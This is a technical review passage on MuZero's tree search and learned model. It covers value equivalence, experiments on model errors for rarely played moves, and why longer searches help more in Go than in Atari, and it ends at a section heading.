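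The policy targets come from MuZero's own searches, which usually choose better moves than the prior alone. Training the prior to predict the search's choices improves it, and a better prior makes the next searches stronger. New games always use recent versions of the networks, so the model keeps getting data on the moves its searches currently favour. The model gets no direct data on moves that MuZero searches but doesn't play.

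### One simulation, step by step

MCTS builds a tree in which the nodes are latent states and the branches are moves. Each branch stores the number of times the search has taken it (N(s, a)), the average value found below it (Q(s, a)), and its prior probability (P(s, a)). Each simulation adds one node to the tree. During training, MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

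A simulation starts at the root, which represents the real position. At every node it selects the move with the highest score

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · [1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652)],

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from that node. The Q term favours moves that have done well so far. The rest is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. The logarithm makes little difference until a node has thousands of visits.

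Suppose the root has three moves and 100 visits so far, with values between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The simulation selects C, even though C's only result so far was poor, because one visit is little evidence. It then follows the same rule down the tree until it takes a move that has no node yet.

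At this point the search adds a new node to the tree. The dynamics function computes the node's latent state and reward, and the prediction function computes its value and the priors for its moves. The simulation ends there, without playing the game out, so the value function has to account for everything that happens afterwards.

In the backup, the search passes the result up the path it took. If the path has l moves, the return from the node k moves below the root is

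G_k = Σ_{τ=0..l−1−k} γ^τ r_{k+1+τ} + γ^(l−k) v_l,

and each branch on the path averages its return into its Q. Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales Q using the lowest and highest values found in the tree. Board games have no discount and no rewards along the way, so G is just the new node's value. If that value is 0.3 for the player choosing between A, B and C, C's average rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Its selection score nevertheless falls to 0.62, because it now has two visits, and the next simulation selects B.

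After the last simulation, MuZero chooses a move according to the visit counts. It is therefore unlikely to play a move that has a high average value but few visits.

### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game in three places where MuZero has to rely on what it has learned:

| Used in the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move | exact simulator | dynamics function |
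| Legal moves | excludes illegal moves at every node | excludes them only at the root |
| End of the game | stops and uses the true result | can search past the end, using predicted values |

MuZero can exclude illegal moves at the root because it can query the real environment for the legal ones. Below the root, it relies on the policy prior, which soon learns to give illegal moves almost no probability because they never occur in the recorded games and never receive visits at the root.

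This discourages illegal moves without forbidding them. If an illegal move has a prior of 0.0001, its bonus is about 0.004 at a node with 800 visits, and the search will almost certainly not try it. At a node with 400,000 visits the bonus is about 0.27, so a very long search could try the move, most likely in a position where all the legal moves look bad.

During training, MuZero treats a finished game as a state that never changes. When the five training steps run past the last move, the value target remains the final result. The model should therefore keep predicting a win if a simulation continues beyond a won position.

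Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, checked this with a small version of MuZero trained on Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In each of 500 games, they applied the dynamics function for up to 100 steps past the end of the game. The predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps, twice the length of the training sequences. In one search tree, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the model still predicted a win for Black. The trees also contained illegal moves, such as a stone placed on an occupied point.

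### Value equivalence

PETS and MBPO train their models to give a high likelihood to the recorded next state. Every part of the state counts towards that likelihood, whether or not it affects the return. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proposed instead, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that a model only has to be right about what the planner will use.

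Take a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number. One step of planning replaces v with the expected reward plus the discounted v of the next state:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

Let T̂_π be the same calculation as T_π, but with the model's rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if T̂_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies. With smaller sets, imperfect models can qualify too.

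For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of ten cells and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the last cell. A television on the wall shows one of 1,000 pictures, chosen at random at every step, so there are 10,000 possible states. A model tracks the robot's position correctly but always predicts that the television will show picture 1. It predicts the wrong next state 99.9% of the time, but it gives the correct value for every policy that ignores the television.

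The simulation lemma would guarantee almost nothing here, because the model's total variation error is 0.999. With γ at 0.99, even the tight bound allows the model's values to be wrong by about 99 out of a possible 100. The actual error for these policies is zero, but the model can still be wrong about others. For example, a policy that turns back whenever picture 7 appears would do so about once in 1,000 steps in the real corridor, but almost never in the model.

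Ignoring irrelevant details helps most when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with maximum-likelihood models on two small grid tasks and cart-pole, training both kinds on data from a random policy. They restricted the models' capacity, planned in each model and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was very limited.

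Value equivalence has drawbacks too. A model that has discarded the robot's height can't be reused if the task changes from running to jumping, whereas MOPO could reuse its recordings with a new reward. The training signal can also be weak. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, MuZero scored 0, while R2D2, a model-free program, scored 2,061. This is mainly a failure to explore, but it also leaves the model with little to learn. If MuZero never finds a reward, all its reward and value targets are zero, and a model can match them perfectly while ignoring the state.

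### How much MuZero's loss guarantees

A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the definition further. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy's value in the model equals its true value in every state, v̂_π(s) = v_π(s), even if the model's individual steps are wrong.

One of their constructions shows how different such a model can be from the real environment. Suppose the environment alternates between states A and B, with a reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. With γ at 0.9, A is worth 5.26 and B is worth 4.74. A model in which the agent never moves, and earns 0.526 per step in A or 0.474 in B, gets both values right even though all its transitions and rewards are wrong. MuZero's reward loss would penalise such a model in Atari, but there is no reward loss in board games.

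A planner is guaranteed to find an optimal policy if its model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. Leaving out one policy removes the guarantee, because that policy could be the only optimal one. Even the ten-state environments in the horizon experiments had 1,024 deterministic policies.

MuZero's loss covers far less. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a smoothness assumption and with some details of the algorithm simplified, a low loss ensures approximately correct values for the policy that generated the training games. But a search has to compare that policy with alternatives, and the theory doesn't cover their values. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines how accurate the model's values for these alternatives are in practice.

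They also tried to widen the guarantee by storing some of MuZero's earlier policies and their value functions, and training the model to predict those values too. This produced a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games. Their version of MuZero had no store of old games, and such a store might provide some of the same benefit.

Randomness causes a separate problem. *λ-models* (2023) and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) prove that if a model draws its own random outcomes, minimising MuZero's value loss can give wrong values even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a position is worth 1 or 0. The model's simulated toss is independent of the one in the recorded game, so half of its simulated wins get a target of 0 and half of its losses get a target of 1. Training then pulls both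 values towards 0.5. This does not affect Go, chess or shogi, where the moves completely determine the next position.

### Playing strength and search time

At 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and became stronger at Go, though probably only slightly. In *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, a discussion on a Go players' forum, one user estimated MuZero's Elo rating at 5,161 and AlphaZero's at about 4,987, based on the published graphs. A 174-point difference in Elo, a measure of playing strength, means the stronger player should win about 73% of games.

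MuZero achieved this with less computation per node. Its dynamics network has 16 residual blocks (the groups of layers that do most of the computation), compared with 20 in AlphaZero's network. One possible reason is that a latent state can carry forward analysis from the previous node, whereas AlphaZero's network analyses every position from scratch.

Whether longer searches improve play is a stronger test of the model. When Schrittwieser and colleagues increased a fully trained MuZero's search time in Go from 0.1 to 50 seconds per move, its rating rose by more than 1,000 points, which they compare to the difference between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. A player with a 1,000-point lead should win about 99.7% of games.

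MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. With search times of up to about 10 seconds, it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with an exact simulator. At a constant search speed, 10 seconds allows about 80,000 simulations, 100 times as many as in training. If the search had mainly been finding errors in the learned model, MuZero should have fallen far behind AlphaZero well before search times reached 10 seconds.

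The results for the longest searches are less clear. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the two curves as matching almost perfectly. The forum user read the same graph as showing MuZero ahead up to about 20 seconds and AlphaZero ahead from 20 to 50. If that is right, AlphaZero gained more from very long searches, which would suggest errors in the learned model had started to limit MuZero. But the two programs have different networks, so the graph doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The published test of search time covers Go, not chess or shogi.

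Longer searches helped much less in Atari. MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move, and its average score across the 57 games rose until about 100 simulations, then declined slightly. By contrast, longer search halved DINO-WM's success rate on the Wall task. MuZero had the best score on 37 of the 57 games in a comparison with random play, human players and three earlier programs.

Search helps MuZero during training as well as during play. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained separate copies of MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man, using between 5 and 50 simulations per move. More simulations led to faster learning and a higher final score. Even six or seven simulations gave good results, although that is too few to try all eight of the game's possible actions. This suggests that the networks generalise from the actions the search has tried to those it hasn't.

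Guei and colleagues found a similar difference between board games and Atari with much smaller networks, trained with only 16 to 18 simulations per move. In Gomoku and in Go on a 9-by-9 board, playing strength kept rising with more simulations. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands. In Pong, more simulations made no difference because the agent already got the best possible score.

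These searches went far beyond the five steps used in training. In 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku, the average tree depth was about 15 moves with 400 simulations and 30 with more than 10,000. Pong has fewer actions to search over, and its trees reached a depth of 15 with 50 simulations and 30 with just over 400. At a depth of 30, the search depends on a latent state produced by applying the dynamics function 30 times in a row, each time to its previous output, which is six times as many steps as in training.

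## Tests of what MuZero's learned model gets wrong

MuZero trains its model only on moves the agent has played, but its search also has to evaluate moves the agent rarely or never plays. Most tests of how well the model handles such moves use control tasks and video games. *What model does MuZero learn?*, by Jinke He and three colleagues, tests MuZero on cart-pole, a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout, and saved copies of the networks throughout training.

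### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar actions

One test compared the total discounted reward that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the same actions earned in the real environment. Each sequence started from a state that the agents had reached in their own play. The test did not use the value function, so any error came from the model.

For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with their length, even within the ten steps (five in Breakout) that the model had been trained to predict. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

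On the cart-pole, which has two actions, they next tested all 256 possible sequences of eight actions. On the other two tasks, they tested every possible sequence of four actions. On all three tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. The pattern seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because the agent's choices became less varied.

The researchers also used the saved copies to test a model from one stage of training on the agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If a model doesn't predict that a better policy will earn more reward, searching with it for longer won't help the agent find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different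 policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

These experiments measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so they don't show how often the model was too optimistic, which is the kind of error that exploitation requires.

### Searching without the policy prior

The agents scored much higher with search than with the policy prior alone, but the value function could have caused that gain. To isolate the model's contribution, Jinke He and colleagues removed the value function from the search. They instead evaluated each new node by taking random actions from it in the model and adding up the predicted rewards. They limited the planning horizon to 16 steps in cart-pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

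They ran this search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. The results in the learned model were:

| Task | Uniform prior | Policy prior, with enough simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | worked to some extent | better than the policy prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | failed completely | better than the policy prior alone |
| Breakout | failed completely | no better than the policy prior alone |

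They also ran both searches with the true dynamics. On the cart-pole, the search with a uniform prior did far better with the true dynamics than with the learned model, so model errors were clearly hurting its performance. In Lunar Lander, removing the policy prior hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true dynamics, which also suggests model error. That was not true in Breakout, where the failure may have another cause, such as random play revealing too little about which action is best.

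On the cart-pole and in Lunar Lander, even when the search used the policy prior, it improved on that prior much less with the learned model than with the true dynamics. But this test is harsher than MuZero's normal search, because the Lunar Lander simulations ran for up to 128 steps, although the model had trained on only ten, and used random actions that the agent would rarely choose.

The policy prior appears to help partly by keeping the search where the model is more accurate. On the cart-pole, after 2,000 training steps, simulations guided by the policy prior stayed closer to the actions that prior favoured than simulations with a uniform prior did, and the model made smaller errors in them. He and colleagues compared the two priors this way only on the cart-pole, but on all three tasks the model was more accurate about the actions the agent usually takes.

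### The penalty in MuZero's search

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain mathematically why the search stays near the prior. Let q_a be the search's current value for action a, p_a its prior probability, and y_a its share of the visits. They showed that the visit shares approximately maximise

Σ_a q_a y_a − λ_N KL(p, y), where λ_N = c√N/(A + N).

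Here N is the number of simulations so far and A is the number of actions. The factor c, from MuZero's selection formula, starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. The first term favours actions with high values. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, Σ_a p_a log(p_a/y_a), which is zero when the visit shares match the prior and very large when an action with high prior probability gets almost no visits.

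To see the connection, count one extra visit for every action, so that y_a = (1 + n_a)/(A + N), where n_a is the number of visits to a. The selection formula then becomes

q_a + λ_N p_a/y_a.

This is also the rate at which the penalised objective rises as y_a increases, so each simulation goes to the action that would raise the objective fastest. If the values stayed fixed, every visit share would be within (A − 1)/(A + N) of its ideal level, which is about 2 percentage points for two actions and 50 simulations.

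The penalty weakens as the search continues, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Suppose a familiar move has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.5. An unfamiliar move has a prior of 0.01, and the model overrates it at 0.6. If these values don't change, the ideal visit shares are:

| Simulations | Penalty weight λ_N | Share for the overrated move |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 2% |
| 800 | 0.045 | 55% |
| 80,000 | 0.010 | 90% |

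With 50 simulations, as in MuZero's Atari training, the prior almost cancels the error. With 800, the number MuZero uses to train on board games, the overrated move gets most of the visits. In a real search the values do change, because each visit adds a position below the move and may show that the move is bad. But the example suggests that the prior alone can't explain why MuZero keeps improving in Go with 100 times as many simulations as in training.

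This penalty uses the agent's usual moves as a rough guide to where the model has data, rather than estimating the model's uncertainty as the penalties in MOPO and MOReL do. It discourages good unfamiliar moves as much as bad ones.

The mathematics applies to any game where the search uses this formula, but Grill and colleagues ran their experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. They replaced the visit shares with the exact solution of the penalised problem. On Ms. Pac-Man, this improved learning substantially when the agent had only five simulations per move, but the two versions performed about equally well with 24 or more.

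### Errors in the value function

The policy prior also protects the search from errors in the value function. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignores the prior and picks the action with the highest value it finds. Performance collapsed when they tested it on the tasks of seven trained agents, which included Atari games, simulated robots and Sokoban.

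Performance also collapsed when they replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, leaving the value function as the only learned part the search relied on. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once. Choosing the action with the highest value then did much worse than following the prior without any search. The value function was probably less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes, so it overestimated some of them. Sims and colleagues found a similar problem in offline learning, where policies exploited the critic even with a perfect model.

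Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on a limited number of mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man, and tested them on new mazes. With the learned model, the score rose slightly as search increased to 125 simulations, then dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, which has no model errors, the score still fell, but not until 3,125 simulations.

On the original seven tasks, they increased the search at test time to 625 simulations per move, at least 12 times as many as in training. This helped slightly on Sokoban and Acrobot, hurt on Minipacman, and made no clear overall difference on the other four.

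### Learning from fixed datasets

These errors should matter more in offline learning. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) nevertheless trained MuZero offline without a penalty for uncertainty or any explicit constraint to keep the policy near the data. Their version, MuZero Unplugged, runs new searches from the recorded states as its networks improve, and uses the results as new training targets for the policy prior and the value function.

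MuZero Unplugged was tested on 46 Atari games, with 200 million recorded frames for each. In 44 of the games, it matched or beat the agent that had produced the data. Its median score was 265, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is that agent's performance. Search during play also helped. When the same networks were used to choose the highest-value action instead, the median was 240, and sampling from the policy prior gave 203.

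So search in a model trained on fixed data can be useful without an explicit penalty, at least when the data are plentiful. Results were mixed with only 2 million frames. MuZero Unplugged lost heavily in Pong, scoring −16.2 while the model-free method CQL scored 19.3, but it did far better than CQL on Asterix, Breakout and Seaquest. With 20 million frames, its Pong score rose to 15.6.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, argued that tree search is risky offline because it can leave the region covered by the data, and errors then compound as the search goes deeper. Their method, ROSMO, looks only one step ahead in the model. It also trains the policy to imitate recorded actions that the model rates as better than the policy's average.

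ROSMO scored 194% on the Atari benchmark with far less computation than MuZero Unplugged, which scored 151%, so good results on these games don't require deep search. But ROSMO both shortens the search and constrains the policy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from errors deep in MuZero's search.

### What the latent states preserve

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on cart-pole and on Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They traced a successful run through latent space twice, once by encoding each real observation and once by encoding only the first observation and applying the dynamics function from there. The two paths often separated and ended in quite different regions.

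MuZero's loss doesn't require the paths to match, and a mismatch doesn't necessarily make the predictions wrong. In another test, the Mountain Car agents saw the real state only at intervals and relied on their models in between. All of them still solved the task when observations were ten steps apart, although the models had trained on three-step predictions.

An agent trained with an extra loss that pulled the predicted latent states towards the encoded ones could solve the task even with 200 steps between observations. This test used only one training run of each version. The extra loss made learning faster on Mountain Car but didn't help on the cart-pole. There, MuZero succeeded about 75% of the time, while a version of AlphaZero with exact dynamics succeeded consistently.

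Similar losses can help an agent cope with new surroundings. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. The scores run from 0 to 1, the best possible:

| Agent | Score on new levels |
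|---|---|
| Model-free Q-learning | 0.36 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to tell nearby moments from unrelated ones | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own future latent states | 0.64 |

A separate network was trained to reconstruct images from ordinary MuZero's latent states, without affecting the agent, to see what those states contained. In the game Chaser, the latent states held the character's exact position at the current step but not five steps ahead. The agent trained to reconstruct images kept track of the position across several steps. MuZero's usual loss apparently did not preserve details that matter on new levels.

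The extra losses made little difference when the agents trained on only ten levels. Reconstructing images also didn't help a simulated robot arm transfer to new tasks. Anand and colleagues suggest that a value-equivalent model may be too specialized to its training tasks. They measured scores, so the results don't show whether the extra losses made the model harder to exploit.

### Evidence from Go and Gomoku

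Hamrick and colleagues used 9-by-9 Go in part of their study. When their MuZero agent searched with 150 simulations per move, it won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level. It won 40% without search at test time.

They also varied how the agent used deep search during training. In this table, 0 is the performance of an untrained agent and 100 that of the full MuZero agent:

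| Use of deep search | Median of eight tasks | 9-by-9 Go |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets only | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Both | 90.3 | 55.5 |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100 | 100 |

On most tasks, search helped mainly during training, and the resulting policy prior played almost as well without it. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and Acrobot. In Go, deeper trees during training produced stronger policy priors (a rank correlation of 0.96 between depth and strength), although looking two moves ahead was enough to train a reasonably good one. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the agent worse (a correlation of −0.88).

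These results show that the learned model in Go was accurate enough for search to help considerably. But Hamrick and colleagues left Go out of their experiments with breadth-first search and larger search budgets, so those experiments don't show how much the Go agent depends on its prior to avoid errors.

Guei and colleagues trained a decoder network to turn the latent states of their Go, Gomoku and Atari agents back into boards or screens. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded stones stayed accurate for a few predicted moves but were blurred by the 20th. In Breakout, the decoder could not recover the ball even from the latent state of the current screen. Over whole games, the decoded Go and Gomoku positions followed the real ones fairly well, while long predictions in Atari drifted away from the real game.

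The decoder's loss also trained the agents' own networks, so the images may show more detail than an ordinary MuZero agent would keep. Adding this loss didn't make the agents clearly stronger or weaker overall. The model was less accurate in positions from early training, which the finished agent would rarely reach. Illegal moves in the Gomoku search tree also produced blurred boards.

They then compared the predicted values with the values the network gave after seeing the real positions. In Go, the error of a single prediction grew with the number of moves predicted. The average of 15 or 30 successive predictions was much more accurate, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. The result in Gomoku was similar. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's errors there were consistently in the same direction.

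Guei and colleagues calculated these averages along games the agents played. A search also averages values for moves the agent seldom plays, and the model predicted those moves worst on the cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The Go and Gomoku experiments don't show whether errors cancel as well for such moves.

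## Why MuZero suffers less in board games

MuZero's model makes larger errors on moves the agent rarely plays, yet in Go MuZero kept getting stronger with searches 100 times longer than in training. Its Atari agents stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move. The Go and Atari agents share most of their design, which makes it difficult to explain both results.

| Proposed explanation | Most informative comparison | Status |
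|---|---|---|
| A network can learn the rules of board games accurately | Models with and without chance in the game 2048; learned and exact models in Atari | supported |
| MuZero had far more data | Go and Atari agents with equal amounts of training | shown to be insufficient alone |
| Each search starts from the real position, stops at a value estimate and follows the policy prior | Go and Atari agents, which share all three features | supported as protection, but does not explain the difference |
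| Outcomes are bounded, with no rewards along the way | none | conjectured |
| Averaging dilutes errors | Averaged value errors in Go and Pong | supported |
| The opponent's replies correct optimistic errors | 2048, which has no opponent | conjectured |
| Self-play exposes overrated moves | Models retrained on a policy's own games, in other systems | conjectured for Go |

### Rules that a network can learn

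In Go, chess and shogi, the position and the move completely determine the next position. Both players see the whole board, and each point or square has only a few possible contents. PETS and MBPO had to predict joint angles and speeds, where a small error stays in the state and can grow. A network that represents a stone slightly too faintly may still treat it as a stone at the next step, so the error can disappear. This advantage of discrete states is a conjecture, but the effect of chance in a game has been tested directly.

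In 2048, a single player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid and merges equal ones. After each move, a new tile appears in a random empty square. MuZero's dynamics function predicts only one next latent state for each move, so it cannot represent the different places where the tile might appear.

A deterministic model can make longer search harmful in a game with chance events. Suppose a risky move leads to a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the player has a winning reply and plays it. If it lands tails, no reply wins, and the player plays something else. In the recorded games, the risky move followed by the winning reply always wins, so the model can learn that this sequence wins. The search then treats the result of the toss as the player's choice, values the risky move at close to 1, and prefers it to a safe move worth 0.6. Looking only one move ahead would have given the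 risky move its correct value of 0.5.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which adds chance to MuZero's model. The model first predicts the afterstate, which is the position after the player's move but before chance acts. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice. The model then gives a probability for each chance outcome and computes the next latent state from the afterstate and the outcome. The search selects moves with MuZero's usual formula but draws chance outcomes at random with the predicted probabilities, so it cannot choose favorable ones.

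During training, another network assigns one of a fixed set of codes to what actually happened next, and the model uses that code as the chance outcome. A recorded win after heads therefore affects only the value of heads, which avoids the problem described earlier with models that sample their own coin tosses.

In his 2022 blog post on Stochastic MuZero, Schrittwieser reports that it strongly outperformed MuZero in the game 2048. HyperAI's page for *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* lists rounded average scores of 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero and 300,000 for MuZero. AlphaZero, which searched with an exact simulator, also scored about 500,000.

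In Go, which served as the control, Stochastic MuZero played as well as MuZero, and its model learned to predict a single outcome for every move. Since Stochastic MuZero had no advantage in a game without chance, its advantage in 2048 probably came from modelling chance. However, the scores do not show how much of MuZero's disadvantage came from exploitation, because a deterministic model also gives the agent worse training targets.

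Longer search can help even when a game's rules are not deterministic. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero's model learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and the program played better with more simulations. Using a much smaller search, it beat the program GNUbg at its Grandmaster setting, which examines several million positions per move.

Deterministic rules are not enough to prevent model errors either. The three tasks in *What model does MuZero learn?* were deterministic and fully observable, and MuZero's model still made large errors on unfamiliar actions.

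Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the Atari agents gained less from search because their models were less accurate. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator while keeping the trained policy prior and value function. With 625 simulations per move, the score on Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled. But part of the gain may come from information that the simulator contains and the agent cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

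The exact simulator made little difference on most of the other tasks. The median improvement over the normal agent across all seven tasks was only about 2 percentage points, and more simulations did not help in the Atari game Hero. Model error therefore seems to limit search in some video games. In others, the policy prior may already play about as well as search could make it play, in which case performance would plateau even with a perfect model.

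Guei and colleagues found that prediction errors grew more slowly in board games than in Atari, and they suggest that visually simple observations are easier to learn. Their Go agent receives 18 yes-or-no values for each point on the board, while the Atari agents receive eight colour images of 96 by 96 pixels. But Gomoku needs only four values per point, and the network represented Gomoku positions less accurately than Go positions, possibly because the Gomoku board is larger. The comparison with Atari isn't perfectly controlled, since only the Atari agents trained with an extra loss.

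### How much data MuZero had

MuZero trained on far more data than the robot-control methods. In board games, it used a million batches of 2,048 positions each. The figure for PETS below assumes that each of its 100 trials lasted the usual 1,000 steps:

| Agent | Amount of data |
|---|---|
| PETS, half-cheetah | about 100,000 real steps |
| MBPO, Ant | 300,000 real steps |
| Small MuZero agents trained by Guei and colleagues | 31 million training samples |
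| MuZero, each Atari game | 1 billion training samples |
| MuZero, each board game | 2 billion training samples |

The two kinds of figure are not quite comparable, because PETS and MBPO reused each real step many times, while MuZero sampled only about one in ten of the positions it played. Counting real steps for every method would make the difference larger.

Atari tests whether this much data is enough. MuZero played 20 billion frames of each game, or about five billion decisions, because each action was repeated for four frames. More data improved the agents. A version of MuZero designed to learn from 200 million frames had a median score of 731%, on a scale where 100% is human performance, compared with 2,041% for the version trained on 20 billion. But the plateau at about 100 simulations appeared in the agents trained on 20 billion frames.

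The smaller agents give a closer comparison, because Guei and colleagues used the same number of training samples for every game. Longer searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but eventually lowered the scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, a difference that the amount of training cannot explain. The Go agent also had about 65 times fewer samples than the full MuZero, so longer searches can still help in Go with much less data, although this agent played on a smaller board.

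Even 31 million samples is about 100 times the number of real steps MBPO used on the Ant. A Go model trained on only a few hundred thousand positions might be easy to exploit. Testing that would require training Go agents on different amounts of data and then lengthening their searches.

### What the search prevents

MuZero encodes the actual position again before every real move, so errors in an imagined latent state do not carry over to the next move. MPC has the same advantage. Re-encoding does not protect against errors within a single search, yet in Go MuZero can run tens of thousands of simulations from one encoded position without playing worse.

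MuZero uses a value function in place of long rollouts, as MBPO does. The policy prior keeps most simulations near familiar moves. Search can fail without this protection, which weakens as the search gets longer.

The Atari agents have all three features too, so these features do not explain why longer searches help much more in Go than in Atari. They may explain why the Atari agents' scores only levelled off, while the success rate of CEM with DINO-WM fell by half on the Wall task.

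One difference is that outcomes have a much narrower range in board games than in Atari. In board games, MuZero's search predicts no intermediate rewards, and every value lies between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. In Atari, each imagined step can add a reward that the real game would not give. If the model overestimates the reward by 0.1 at each of 30 steps, the total is almost 3 points too high. The value function can also be wrong by a large amount, because its output can reach about 58,700 points.

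The rescaling that MuZero uses in Atari can spread the effect of such an error to other moves. If Q is the average value of a move, the rescaled value is

(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min),

where Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest averages in the tree so far. Suppose all the averages lie between 100 and 110. Two moves worth 102 and 108 then have rescaled values of 0.2 and 0.8. If the model wrongly values one position elsewhere in the tree at 200, these become 0.02 and 0.08. The difference between the two moves shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06, and the policy prior has more influence on which one the search visits. A single error can therefore hide a real difference between two other moves. This can't happen in Go, where the scale is fixed.

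We can only conjecture how much this matters in practice. Training MuZero on the same game twice, once with points awarded during play and once with only a final win or loss, would test it directly. A fixed scale limits the size of an error, but mistaking a lost position for a won one is still enough to lead to the wrong move.

*What model does MuZero learn?* suggests another reason why model errors may do little damage. The dynamics function may help mainly by giving the networks a better way to represent values and policies, and less through search. This fits the control tasks, where searching the model improved the policy only to a limited extent. It fits Go less well, because search during play made Hamrick and colleagues' Go agent much stronger.

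### Averaging and maximising

Suppose MuZero has visited a move 80 times and one result is too high by 1. MuZero averages the results to get the move's value, so this error raises the value by only 1/80, or 0.0125. A planner that uses the highest result instead can overestimate the value by the full 1.

But an overrated position also attracts more visits, and the effect of the error then depends on the values below it. Suppose the next 320 visits to the move all pass through the overrated position:

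| Visits to the move | Values below the overrated position | Error in the move's average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | not yet explored | 0.0125 |
| 400 | all accurate | 0.0025 |
| 400 | all too high by 1 | 0.80 |

Further search makes the error harmless in the second row but brings nearly all of it back in the third. The outcome in the third row is more likely when the dynamics function is wrong, because every later latent state is computed from the same mistaken one. An error in the value function may affect only one position.

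With unlimited simulations, averaging gives no protection against errors that persist. The search gives more and more of its visits to the move that looks best, so the average approaches the maximum. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of search converges to the optimal policy with one agent, and to the result of perfect play by both sides in a two-player game. With a learned model, the play is perfect only according to the model, including its errors.

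Guei and colleagues use averaging to explain why MuZero can tolerate an inaccurate model. After n visits to a move with true value μ, they write its average as

μ + (1/n) Σ δ_t,

where δ_t is the error of the result at visit t. If the average error tends to zero, longer searches still find the best move. Their measurements of averaged value errors support this for Go but not for Pong.

However, a search returns more often to positions with high estimated values, so it collects more overestimates than underestimates. The measurements came from moves the agents played, so they do not reflect this bias. They also left out Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, the two games in which long searches lowered the score. They therefore support averaging as part of the explanation but do not show that it causes the difference between Go and Atari.

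The breadth-first search experiments don't isolate the effect of averaging either, because that search also ignored the policy prior. A cleaner comparison would keep the prior and change only how the search combines values.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

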